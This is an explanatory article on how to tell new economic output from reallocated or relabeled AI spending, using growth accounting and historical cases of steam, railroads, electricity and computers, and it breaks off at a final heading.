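# Telling new economic activity from reallocated and relabeled spending in the economic signals of transformative AI

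## How can AI spending rise without the economy growing?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how far off it is, forecasters look partly at economic data, including AI companies' revenue, firms' spending on AI, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a given period) and output per hour of work. AI revenue may jump because AI is helping the economy produce more, because firms are buying AI with money they used to spend on other software, or because a vendor has started to call an old product "AI". A chart of AI revenue looks the same in all three cases, but only extra production is evidence that AI is changing how much the economy can make.

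### Definitions that turn on growth

The best-known numerical definition of transformative AI comes from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and defined that impact as growth ten times faster than today's. The economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* restates the threshold as world output growing by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. The factor of ten is based on the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850.

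Other definitions use different thresholds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that follows twelve indicators month by month, requires a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a far shorter time, but specifies no growth rate. Its main example is an economy in which the need for labor no longer limits output. In July 2026, the page reported no decisive evidence of transformation. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, bases its definition on productivity. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity, a measure explained below, to grow at least three to five times as fast as it has historically. If the historical rate were 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent, which is extraordinary by modern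 standards but still well short of Cotra's threshold.

All of these definitions include growth, but Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. Growth is an effect of AI capabilities and can trail them by years, because people have to design new products, test them and build the factories. Predicting AI from GDP is then like predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. Cotra's definition allows for the lag, since it is based on how much the software would affect growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to be reassured by flat GDP, but it doesn't help with the opposite mistake of seeing a number rise and assuming that output rose with it.

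### What GDP includes

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles American GDP. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) gives three routes to the same total. Statisticians can add up the incomes that production generates. They can add up what final users buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Or they can add up the value added of every industry, where

value added = gross output − intermediate purchases

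Intermediate purchases are the goods and services that a business uses up in making something else. In BEA's example, the price of a finished car already covers its tires, so adding the tire plant's sales to the carmaker's would count the tires twice. Adding the rubber maker's sales as well would count the rubber three times. In 2007, U.S. gross output, which includes this double counting, was $26.2 trillion, compared with a GDP of $14.5 trillion.

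In the national accounts, computing services from data centers count as consumption when sold to final users and as intermediate inputs when sold to other industries (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). So a household's chatbot subscription counts directly in GDP, while a law firm's subscription counts only through what the firm sells.

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) give an example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom application, and sells the application for $100. GDP is $100, of which the AI provider contributes $25 and the software company $75, because the $25 is subtracted as a cost. If the software company had written the same application without AI and sold it for the same price, GDP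 would also have been $100. The value of any time the code generator saved is included in the software company's profits, but Highfill and colleagues point out that it can't be identified separately there.

Investment is the exception to the rule about business purchases. When a firm buys something that it will use for more than a year, such as a server or a building, statisticians treat the purchase as final. They have treated software this way since 1999 and research and development since 2013. Such changes in definition raise GDP without any new production. IndustryWeek's *The Economy* reported at the time of the 1999 change that it would add $115 billion to American GDP. As an investment, a data center counts toward GDP at once and in full, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Statisticians then subtract any imported equipment, because another country produced it.

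### Prices, hours and machines

Everything so far is in current dollars, or nominal terms. If all prices doubled, nominal GDP would double and nobody would be better off. Statisticians therefore divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to get real GDP, which is meant to track quantities. When a product improves, they treat the improvement as more quantity. For example, a computer that is twice as good for the same price should count as more output.

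Adjusting AI spending for price changes is hard. Vendors usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) warns that raw token prices mislead, because a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and uses ten million on a job, while a better one costs $5 per million and uses two million. The token price is two and a half times as high, but the job costs $10 instead of $20. A statistician who deflates by token price would record inflation even though the job got cheaper. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) adds that models often improve with no change in price, which standard deflators may miss.

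The choice of deflator can affect measured growth more than anything else. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, adjusts for better chips and better algorithms and finds that "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500 percent in each of 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI grew far more slowly. Almost all of the increase comes from the judgment that a dollar bought far more AI than it had a year before. Even if that judgment is right, it is about the quantity of AI, not how much more the rest of the economy produced with it.

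Productivity statistics go one step further and relate real output to what went into it. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the economy gets more out of the same labor and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the name for that second part. The standard way of splitting the two is growth accounting:

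growth of output = TFP growth + s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of hours

Here s is the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers. The weights rest on the assumption that capital and labor each earn what they add to output. Subtract the growth of hours from both sides and the formula becomes one for labor productivity:

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + s × growth of capital per hour

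Suppose output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and the capital share is 0.4. Capital deepening then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth in output per hour, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 0.8. Now suppose data center construction raises the growth of capital per hour to 5 percent. If the new machines earn a normal return, growth in output per hour rises to 2.8 percent and TFP growth stays at 0.8 percent. If they add nothing to output, growth in output per hour stays at 2 percent and measured TFP growth falls to zero. Because TFP growth is calculated as what is left over, it also includes any errors in the other terms.

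BEA publishes growth accounts by industry. Arora (2026), the agency's director, reports that growth in the information industry's capital was among the top contributors to US real GDP growth between 2021 and 2024, and calls this consistent with a significant contribution from AI investment. It is, but the data don't isolate AI, because the information industry also includes film studios and phone companies. Official statistics have no industry called "AI", and Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, confirm that the national accounts have no line for it either. A more basic limit is that growth accounting shows which inputs grew, but not what investors would have built with the same money if nobody had wanted data centers.

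### Moved money, new names and new output

That missing comparison is with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the technology. Using any of the most important terms for reading AI statistics means making a claim about the counterfactual.

Budget reallocation means paying for AI with money that would otherwise have bought something else. For example, a household might cancel a $20 streaming service and subscribe to a $20 chatbot. The chatbot subscription is final spending, so GDP includes all $20, but GDP doesn't rise because spending on streaming falls by the same amount. AI spending can therefore count as final rather than intermediate without raising GDP.

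Relabeling means calling existing products, staff or spending "AI" without changing what anyone produces. Here the counterfactual differs from reality only in a word.

Genuine expansion means that the economy produces more real output than it would have without AI. Budget reallocation and relabeling describe where AI spending came from, so either can occur alongside expansion. For example, money that a firm moves to AI from another budget can still lead to higher total output.

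"Substitution" can mean either budget reallocation or labor replacement, in which AI does work that people did, and either can happen without the other. A firm that drops one forecasting program for an AI-based one has moved money, but its staff may work exactly as before. A firm whose employees hand their drafting to a free chatbot has replaced labor without spending anything. The claim that AI spending is "mostly substitution" is therefore ambiguous, and not reassuring on its own. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude from their review of growth models that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically and lower labor's share of income. On that account, transformative growth would come about through large-scale labor replacement, so a forecaster who discounts labor replacement along with reallocated budgets would miss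 evidence of that growth.

### Four purchases

This example assumes that all sellers are domestic, prices stay fixed, and business purchases of software and AI count as intermediate inputs. It also assumes that the suppliers buy nothing from other businesses, so their sales equal their value added. The entries are changes in dollars.

| Case | AI spending | AI vendor's value added | Other supplier's value added | Buying firm's value added | GDP |
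|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A firm moves $10 from ordinary software to AI | +10 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| B. A vendor renames a $10 product "AI" | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. A firm spends $10 on AI and sells $15 more to final buyers with the same staff | +10 | +10 | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| D. A firm replaces a $10 outside service with $4 of AI | +4 | +4 | −10 | +6 | 0 at first, up to +6 later |

AI spending rises by the same $10 in A, B and C, but GDP rises only in C, so the vendor's revenue can't be used to distinguish the three cases. Official data don't help much with A because, as Coyle and Poquiz observe, surveys tend to group AI services with other software, so a switch within the software budget doesn't show up.

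Case A also assumes that both purchases are intermediate. If the firm bought a copy of the old software outright, that purchase was investment and counted in GDP. The UN Statistics Division explains that access through the cloud or a subscription would normally be intermediate consumption. A firm that switches from a purchased copy to such access therefore lowers measured GDP by $10 while doing the same work with equally good tools. International Monetary Fund (IMF) guidance recommends recording long-term licenses and subscriptions as the user's assets. This would remove the difference for long contracts, but presumably not for AI that firms pay for by the token.

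The $15 GDP gain in case C is a best case. If the new customers came from a competitor, the competitor's sales fall by $15 and GDP does not change, even though AI spending is still up by $10. The gain is also smaller if the engineers and electricity used to supply the AI vendor's $10 of service would otherwise have produced $10 of something else for final buyers. In that case, the economy gains only $5.

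People tend to misread case D. AI spending rises by $4, less than half of the rise in A. The firm sells what it sold before, so GDP doesn't change. The outside supplier loses $10, the AI vendor gains $4, and the firm keeps $6 more of its revenue as profit. (If the firm had replaced its own employees instead of an outside supplier, the total would be the same, but the loss would fall on its payroll.) On the day of the switch, this looks like budget reallocation at a lower price. But work that used to take $10 of people and equipment now takes $4, so $6 worth of both is free to do something else.

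This turns into growth only if the people who provided the old service find other productive work and someone buys what they now make, most obviously the firm's owners with the $6 they saved. GDP then rises by up to $6, and case D becomes genuine expansion. If the people stay unemployed, GDP stays flat, but output per hour still rises because the economy makes the same things in fewer hours. A technology can keep saving inputs in this way for quite a while with GDP barely moving.

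The fact that an AI only replaced something is therefore a weak reason to dismiss its revenue. Replacing an input with a cheaper one can itself cause growth. The AI in case D only replaced something, but it is worth more to the economy than the AI in case A, which brought in two and a half times the revenue. The test is whether total real output across all firms ends up higher than it would have been without the AI, after counting what happens to the displaced people and money.

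## What did steam, railroads and electricity replace, and what did they add?

Economic historians have applied this test to steam, railroads and electricity with hindsight. People at the time had only diffusion statistics, which measure how much of a technology is in use, such as the horsepower of steam engines, the miles of railroad track, and the share of factory machinery driven by electric motors. Comparing those statistics with historians' later findings about output shows how much a forecaster at the time could have learned from them.

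### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when British industry ran mostly on water wheels. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts steam power at 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and water power at 70,000. Steam had reached 35,000 horsepower by 1800 and equaled water in 1830, at 165,000 each. By 1870 steam had grown to about 2 million horsepower and water to 230,000.

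Water power was still growing a century after Watt's patent. Steam engines mostly took on work that new water wheels might have done, or that no wheel could do, rather than replacing existing wheels. Where water power would have cost a mill owner about the same, a new engine raised the horsepower count but added almost nothing to output.

To estimate what steam added, Crafts used growth accounting, treating steam engines as a separate kind of capital. The capital-deepening part is the engines' share of national income multiplied by the growth of steam horsepower per worker. The TFP part comes from using fewer resources to supply each horsepower. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but engines earned only 0.4 percent of national income, so capital deepening added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. The table shows Crafts's results for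 engines, railways and steamships, and its last column adds up the TFP parts.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam | TFP part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

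*Contribution to growth in British output per worker, percentage points a year (Crafts).*

Steam horsepower nearly quintupled between 1800 and 1830, but steam's contribution to growth took off only decades later, when the cost of steam power fell. Cost was a better guide to the timing than horsepower. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. That cost then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, because engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers that burned far less coal.

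At its peak, steam added 0.41 percentage points a year. Most definitions of transformative AI use the Industrial Revolution as their benchmark, and steam is the technology most associated with it, but Crafts calls it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam. These estimates leave out spillovers, such as those from factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850 and possibly much larger afterward, so including them could raise steam's contribution but would not make it start earlier. The estimates also depend on which uses of steam are counted. In the working paper of the same title, Crafts (2003) left out steamships, and the figure for 1870 to 1910 was 0.21 instead of 0.31.

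Growth accounting leaves open the harder question of what would have happened without the new technology, as Crafts warns. The economic historian Robert Fogel took the strict view that investors would have earned the normal return on something else, so capital deepening shouldn't count as a contribution. On that view only the last column of the table counts, and steam's contribution between 1830 and 1850, the years of the great railway boom, drops from 0.20 points to 0.04. By 1855 the capital in British railways equaled 30 percent of GDP, and Fogel's view implies that most of the growth accountants would credit to it was reallocated investment.

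### Railroads

Fogel's own subject was American railroads, and *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) set out the method that historians call social savings. The question is how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 without trains. Fogel began with the farm products that Americans actually shipped that year and the places they shipped them between. The next step was to work out the bill for moving the same goods over the same distances by river, lake and canal, with horse-drawn wagons to and from the water. Water freight rates were low, so Fogel added costs that the rates left out, such as cargo lost on the way, extra loading and unloading, and the larger stocks that merchants would have needed because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. Then:

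social saving = (cost by water and wagon − cost by rail) ÷ gross national product

For farm products, the answer was a little under 3 percent. This was surprisingly small, because most people had assumed that railroads were essential to American economic growth.

Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper bound on the loss from not having railroads. If shipping a ton costs $1 by rail and $3 by water, and 100 tons travel by rail, the social saving is $200. But at $3 a ton, farmers might ship only 60 tons and eat or sell the rest nearby. Those 60 tons would cost $120 more to move. Shipping each of the other 40 tons is worth less than $3 to the farmers, so losing rail service would cost them less than $2 on each. The total loss is therefore below $200, and the social saving overstates it by assuming that all 100 tons would still be shipped.

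Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, approached the question through land prices. They built a database of railroads and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and used the results to measure each county's "market access". In simplified form:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

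Here θ (theta) governs how quickly trade falls as it gets more expensive. A county has good market access when it can cheaply reach many people. The paper compares changes in market access between 1870 and 1890 with changes in the value of farmland, and finds that a 1 percent rise in access went with a rise of about 1.1 percent in land value. Land values are a good measure because workers and money leave a county that has become a poor place to farm, but the land stays and its price falls.

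This design also accounts for trade that a new railroad line can draw away from neighboring counties. Market access changes in every county whenever the network changes, including counties with no track of their own, so the estimate includes the neighbors' losses. Simply comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that didn't would count any trade that moved between them as growth.

Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing every railroad in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64 percent. Fogel had argued that new canals could have done much of the railroads' work, but in their model feasible canals would have recovered only 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads 20 percent. The 64 percent fall can't be compared directly with Fogel's estimate that railroads saved 3 percent of national product, because land value is a stock and national product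 is a yearly flow. When the loss is converted into yearly income, successive versions of the calculation range from a little above Fogel's figure to about double it, so the two methods disagree less about farming than their headline numbers suggest.

The larger disagreement is about factories. Fogel's upper bound holds only if every business elsewhere in the economy already uses the right amount of labor, materials and equipment, so that the last $10 of inputs produces just $10 of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, dropped this assumption and found that manufacturers in many counties used too few inputs, so another $10 of them would have produced more than $10 of goods. If a factory could produce $13 of goods with that $10, and a railroad lets it reach more customers, it expands and draws the inputs from places where they produced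 only $10 of goods. National output rises by $3, which the freight bill doesn't include. Fogel's figure can therefore be too low, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg conclude that the railroads' effect on national productivity was substantial.

Case A in the previous section left GDP unchanged only because the $10 was equally productive in both places. In the factories Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied, by contrast, moving inputs was itself the source of growth. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether a reallocation adds output without knowing how productive the money was before and after the move.

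A forecaster watching the railroads would have looked at track, traffic and investment, but investment was a poor guide to use. In Britain, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, then by only 0.4 percent a year after 1870. Train miles kept rising, from about 60 million a year in the early 1850s to 200 million by the mid-1870s and over 400 million by 1910. Historians now have far better records than anyone had in 1890, but they still disagree about whether the gain from railroads was small or large, because there is no record of the economy without railroads.

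### Electricity

Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, and the census counted their horsepower. The table combines the motor figures from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* with figures for total machine-driving power and productivity from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Motors as share of machine-driving power | Motors running on purchased power | Output per hour (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
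|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | 5% | 37% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 25% | 36% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 53% | 57% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78% | 64% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of the mechanical power used in factories rose from a twentieth to more than half. Output per unit of capital fell by 30 percent over those years, and output per hour rose by 28 percent, compared with 46 percent in the previous twenty years, when factories had hardly any electric motors. Output per hour then rose by 72 percent over the next ten years, although a forecaster in 1919 could have concluded, on good evidence, that electricity was an expensive replacement for steam.

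Devine attributes the delay to how factories first used electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and the machines had to stand in rows under the shafts. Early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, motors sat in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

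The next arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy for driving machinery made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the savings were typically less than 1 percent of those costs. A social-savings calculation for electric motors around 1900 would have given a tiny figure, which would have been about right for the motors then in use.

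Steam engines still supplied the power for much of this early electrification. In 1909, 64 percent of motor capacity ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, mostly with steam engines. Counting both those engines and the motors they powered would count the same horsepower twice. Atack and Bateman's total avoids this by leaving out motors that ran on a factory's own power. The capacity of factories' own engines and water wheels grew from 9.6 million horsepower in 1899 to 19.4 million in 1919, so in these two decades electricity was replacing shafts and belts, not engines.

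The big gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. At an engineering meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was an enthusiast and these were the success stories, but even a fraction of that gain would far exceed the coal saving.

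Unit drive was rare until after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the fact that most factory owners had buildings and shafts that still worked and weren't profitable to replace. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and utilities had to offer cheap power. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around motors. David and Wright estimate that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before the war's end, and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause.

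Electricity was probably not the only common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. By the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use less labor whatever powered their machines. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced each other to produce the surge, but their evidence doesn't show how much either would have done alone.

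Some of the gain in Devine's figures also comes from power generation moving from manufacturers to utilities. As factories switched to purchased power, the boilers and generators counted as the utilities' capital, so manufacturing's capital fell relative to its output and its productivity rose without anyone making more goods. David and Wright's figures are less affected by this shift because they count purchased energy as an input, and they still show the surge.

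Data on individual plants provide more convincing evidence of electricity's own role. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised productivity and output relative to those that didn't. The output gain could be partly reallocation, since an electrified mill can grow by taking customers from other mills. The productivity gain is harder to explain this way.

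The economic historian Paul David made this episode famous in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", which used it to explain why computers hadn't yet shown up in productivity figures. The newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts David's observation that at the turn of the century only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory drive. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) ties the 1920s surge to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, rather than to electrification in general. That suggests a forecaster in 1919 should have asked how many machines had their own motor, but Devine notes that nobody ever collected comprehensive data on this. Installed horsepower was a bad substitute, because the same machines often needed five to seven times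 as much motor capacity on unit drive as on group drive, so horsepower could multiply while the machines did the same work.

The surge was also smaller in the whole economy than in manufacturing. TFP in the private domestic economy rose by about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year. Manufacturing in the 1920s would have met the threshold in a definition of transformative AI that requires TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent a year, but the economy as a whole would not have.

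### Cases that everyone already knows succeeded

Historians study steam, railroads and electricity because they eventually transformed the economy, so the long flat stretches at the start of these histories don't show that flat productivity is nothing to worry about. A technology that spread for twenty years without raising productivity and then disappeared would produce the same first twenty years of data. If nine in ten technologies that eventually transform an economy go through a flat stretch, and nine in ten that never do so go through one too, then seeing a flat stretch doesn't help a forecaster judge which kind a new technology is.

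David, who did most to popularize the argument from delay, accepts part of this. He wrote in 2000 that positive effects on productivity are "neither assured" nor safe from the cost of exploring blind alleys, and gave the example of dedicated word processors, which offices bought in the 1970s and personal computers replaced in the 1980s. The argument from delay is also hard to refute, since its defenders can answer any disappointing figure with "not yet". It is stronger when someone can name the missing piece and check for it. High-pressure boilers and unit drive were such pieces, and engineers were discussing both well before their effects appeared in national productivity figures.

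*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers a larger sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though this varied widely. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones, which is a reason to expect shorter delays for AI than for steam. But this sample also leaves out technologies that never caught on anywhere, and the study measures delays in adoption, not in productivity.

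Comin and Martí Mestieri later distinguished how soon a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. Arrival times in rich and poor countries have converged, while the gap in intensity has widened. Counting who has a technology is therefore a poor way to measure how much they use it. Steam use was also uneven within Britain. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, mines and cotton mills still had almost half of the country's steam power, and farms and most services had practically none.

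## How were computers and the internet counted?

Paul David used the dynamo comparison to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth accounting, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (*New York Times Book Review*, July 12, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*). Economists now call this mismatch the Solow paradox. According to Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), growth in American output per hour fell from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent a year afterward, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Businesses bought more and more computers throughout the slow period.

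### Why computers didn't show up

One explanation is that there were too few computers to add much to growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculate that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year in the early 1990s but earned only 1.4 percent of business income. Growth accounting multiplies these two figures, so hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. Triplett reports that assuming unusually high returns on computers raises earlier estimates of this contribution only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

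This explains why computers didn't speed growth up, but not why growth had slowed down. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem".

Another explanation is that statisticians missed the gains. Banks, insurers and business services were among the heaviest users of computers, and their output is hard to measure. Moulton, writing from inside BEA in *GDP and the Digital Economy*, explains that when statisticians had no good price index for a service, they often assumed that its output had grown in line with an input, usually labor. With this method, if a bank's staff processed twice as many payments in the same hours, measured output and productivity stayed the same.

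Measurement errors can explain a slowdown in growth only if the errors grew. A rough guide to how much they could have grown is the GDP share of industries without accurate price indexes, or with only recent ones, which rose from 8.5 percent in 1977 to nearly 15 percent in 1997. If true growth in these industries was 2 points a year higher than measured, their larger share of GDP would account for about 0.13 points of the 1.8-point slowdown. Some of the error would not have affected GDP, because only about 17 percent of business and professional services went to final buyers in 1992. Understating the output of services sold to other businesses makes the suppliers look less productive and their customers more productive.

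David argued that firms had to reorganize before computers could raise their productivity, as factories had with electric motors. Triplett also lists the possibility that computers weren't very productive. As with electricity before 1920, nobody could yet tell from the data which explanation was right.

### How much is a better computer worth?

Measured growth also depends on how statisticians price computers. Until December 1985, BEA held its computer price index constant, so $1 million of computers counted as the same quantity of output in any year, even if the machines had become much faster. BEA then worked with IBM on a hedonic price index, which uses a statistical model of how prices vary with features such as speed and memory to estimate the price of a fixed amount of computing.

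Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, estimate how much quality adjustment for computers adds to real GDP growth. Between 1995 and 1999 the average price of a personal computer fell by 7.7 percent a year, while BEA's hedonic index fell by 33.3 percent. The gap of about 26 points is the improvement in quality. Since computers were only about 1 percent of GDP, the gap added at most a quarter of a point to annual growth. Real GDP grew 1.4 points a year faster in 1995–99 than in 1973–95, so quality adjustment can't explain most of the pickup.

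Skeptics objected that people typed letters no faster on ever more powerful computers. Triplett replies that buyers had paid for the extra capacity, whether or not they used it. That is a fair defense of the index as a measure of computing, but it does not show how much the computing helped users, and today's AI price indexes have the same gap. Better evidence that the index measured computing correctly comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, who tracked the prices of identical computers over time without a hedonic model. They found that desktop prices fell 30.6 percent a year, compared with 31.0 percent by the hedonic method.

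Falling computer prices also exposed a flaw in BEA's method of calculating real GDP, which valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. If a unit of computing cost $5,000 in the base year and costs $1,000 now, every extra unit counts for five times its current value. BEA fixed this in the mid-1990s by updating the prices every year. The change lowered measured growth in the expansion of 1991–95 by half a percentage point a year, whereas BEA's other improvement had raised measured growth. Computers accounted for about three-fifths of the reduction.

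### The late-1990s acceleration

Productivity growth picked up in about 1996. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel at the Federal Reserve Board divided the increase into its sources, as did Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). The two teams define output differently, but their totals are close.

| Source of faster growth in output per hour | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1990–95 to 1995–98 |
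|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| – information technology | 0.46 | |
| – other capital | 0.04 | |
| TFP growth | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| – making computers and their chips | 0.26 | |
| – making other chips | 0.11 | |
| – rest of the economy | 0.32 | |
| Skills and experience of workers | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Total | 1.05 | 1.00 |

*Percentage points a year. Parts may not add up because of rounding. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures have no matching split.*

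The 0.26 points for making computers are the firmest evidence of new output. Oliner and Sichel inferred them from prices. If chips and computers get much cheaper while the labor and machines used to make them don't, the makers must be getting more from each hour and machine. The estimate therefore depends on the hedonic index being accurate and on makers not having cut prices by accepting lower profits. To check the second condition, they looked at the profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, and found that it had risen.

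The 0.46 points for using information technology are weaker evidence, because nobody observed what the machines did. Growth accountants assume that firms buy equipment until it earns a normal return, and they infer its output from that return. A personal computer in 1997 had to earn 4 percent a year after costs, plus about 30 percent to cover wear and obsolescence and 34 percent to cover its falling price. The method therefore credits $1,000 of computers with $680 of output a year, even if the machines sit unused.

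Other assumptions give very different results. Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computer hardware to output growth at about 0.6 percentage points a year in 1996–99. They report that Karl Whelan got 0.8 by assuming that old machines stay fully productive until firms scrap them, and that Michael Kiley got −0.3 for 1985–98 by assuming that installing new computers disrupts firms' other work.

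On Fogel's strict view of railroads, applied to computers, the 0.46 points wouldn't count at all, because firms would have earned a normal return on something else. The table offers some evidence against full budget reallocation. Other capital per hour also contributed slightly more than before, so firms didn't pay for computers by cutting other investment below its earlier pace. But they might have invested more in other things without the computer boom.

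The 0.32 points from the rest of the economy would include any efficiency that computers gave their users beyond what the machines cost. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence of such gains. TFP had grown mainly among the makers of the technology, while finance and other service industries that bought a lot of it still lagged. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University went further, arguing in 1999 that computer manufacturing explained the whole acceleration once he removed the effect of the business cycle. But BEA revised the national accounts that October, and with the new data Gordon's estimate of the underlying acceleration rose from 0.3 points to 0.5, of which computer manufacturing explained only 0.3.

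The output data were still uncertain. The income and purchase measures of output should agree, but Oliner and Sichel noted that the income measure of business output had grown about half a percentage point a year faster since 1995, a gap as large as their whole estimate for computer use.

### After 2004

Investment in computers fell after 2000, and the contributions of making and using them shrank, but productivity growth stayed high for several more years, so the explanation that had fitted the late 1990s no longer did. Productivity growth then slowed after 2004. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, writing when the slowdown had already begun, projected growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade, only a little below the average since 1995. Instead growth fell by half or more, in most rich countries as well as in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this a "redux" of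 the Solow paradox.

One possible reason is that many innovations raise productivity growth only while they are spreading. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues contrast such innovations with technologies that keep improving and prompting new inventions. Suppose computers and the internet let the economy produce 10 percent more with the same inputs. If firms take ten years to adopt them, productivity growth is about one percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. The economy stays 10 percent larger, which is genuine expansion, but a forecast that assumes the extra growth will continue would be too high.

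The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a bolder projection in a January 2001 essay, arguing that accelerating technology would let the economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checked American growth from 2002 to 2024 and found that it had passed 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021. Growth in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

### The Internet Economy Indicators

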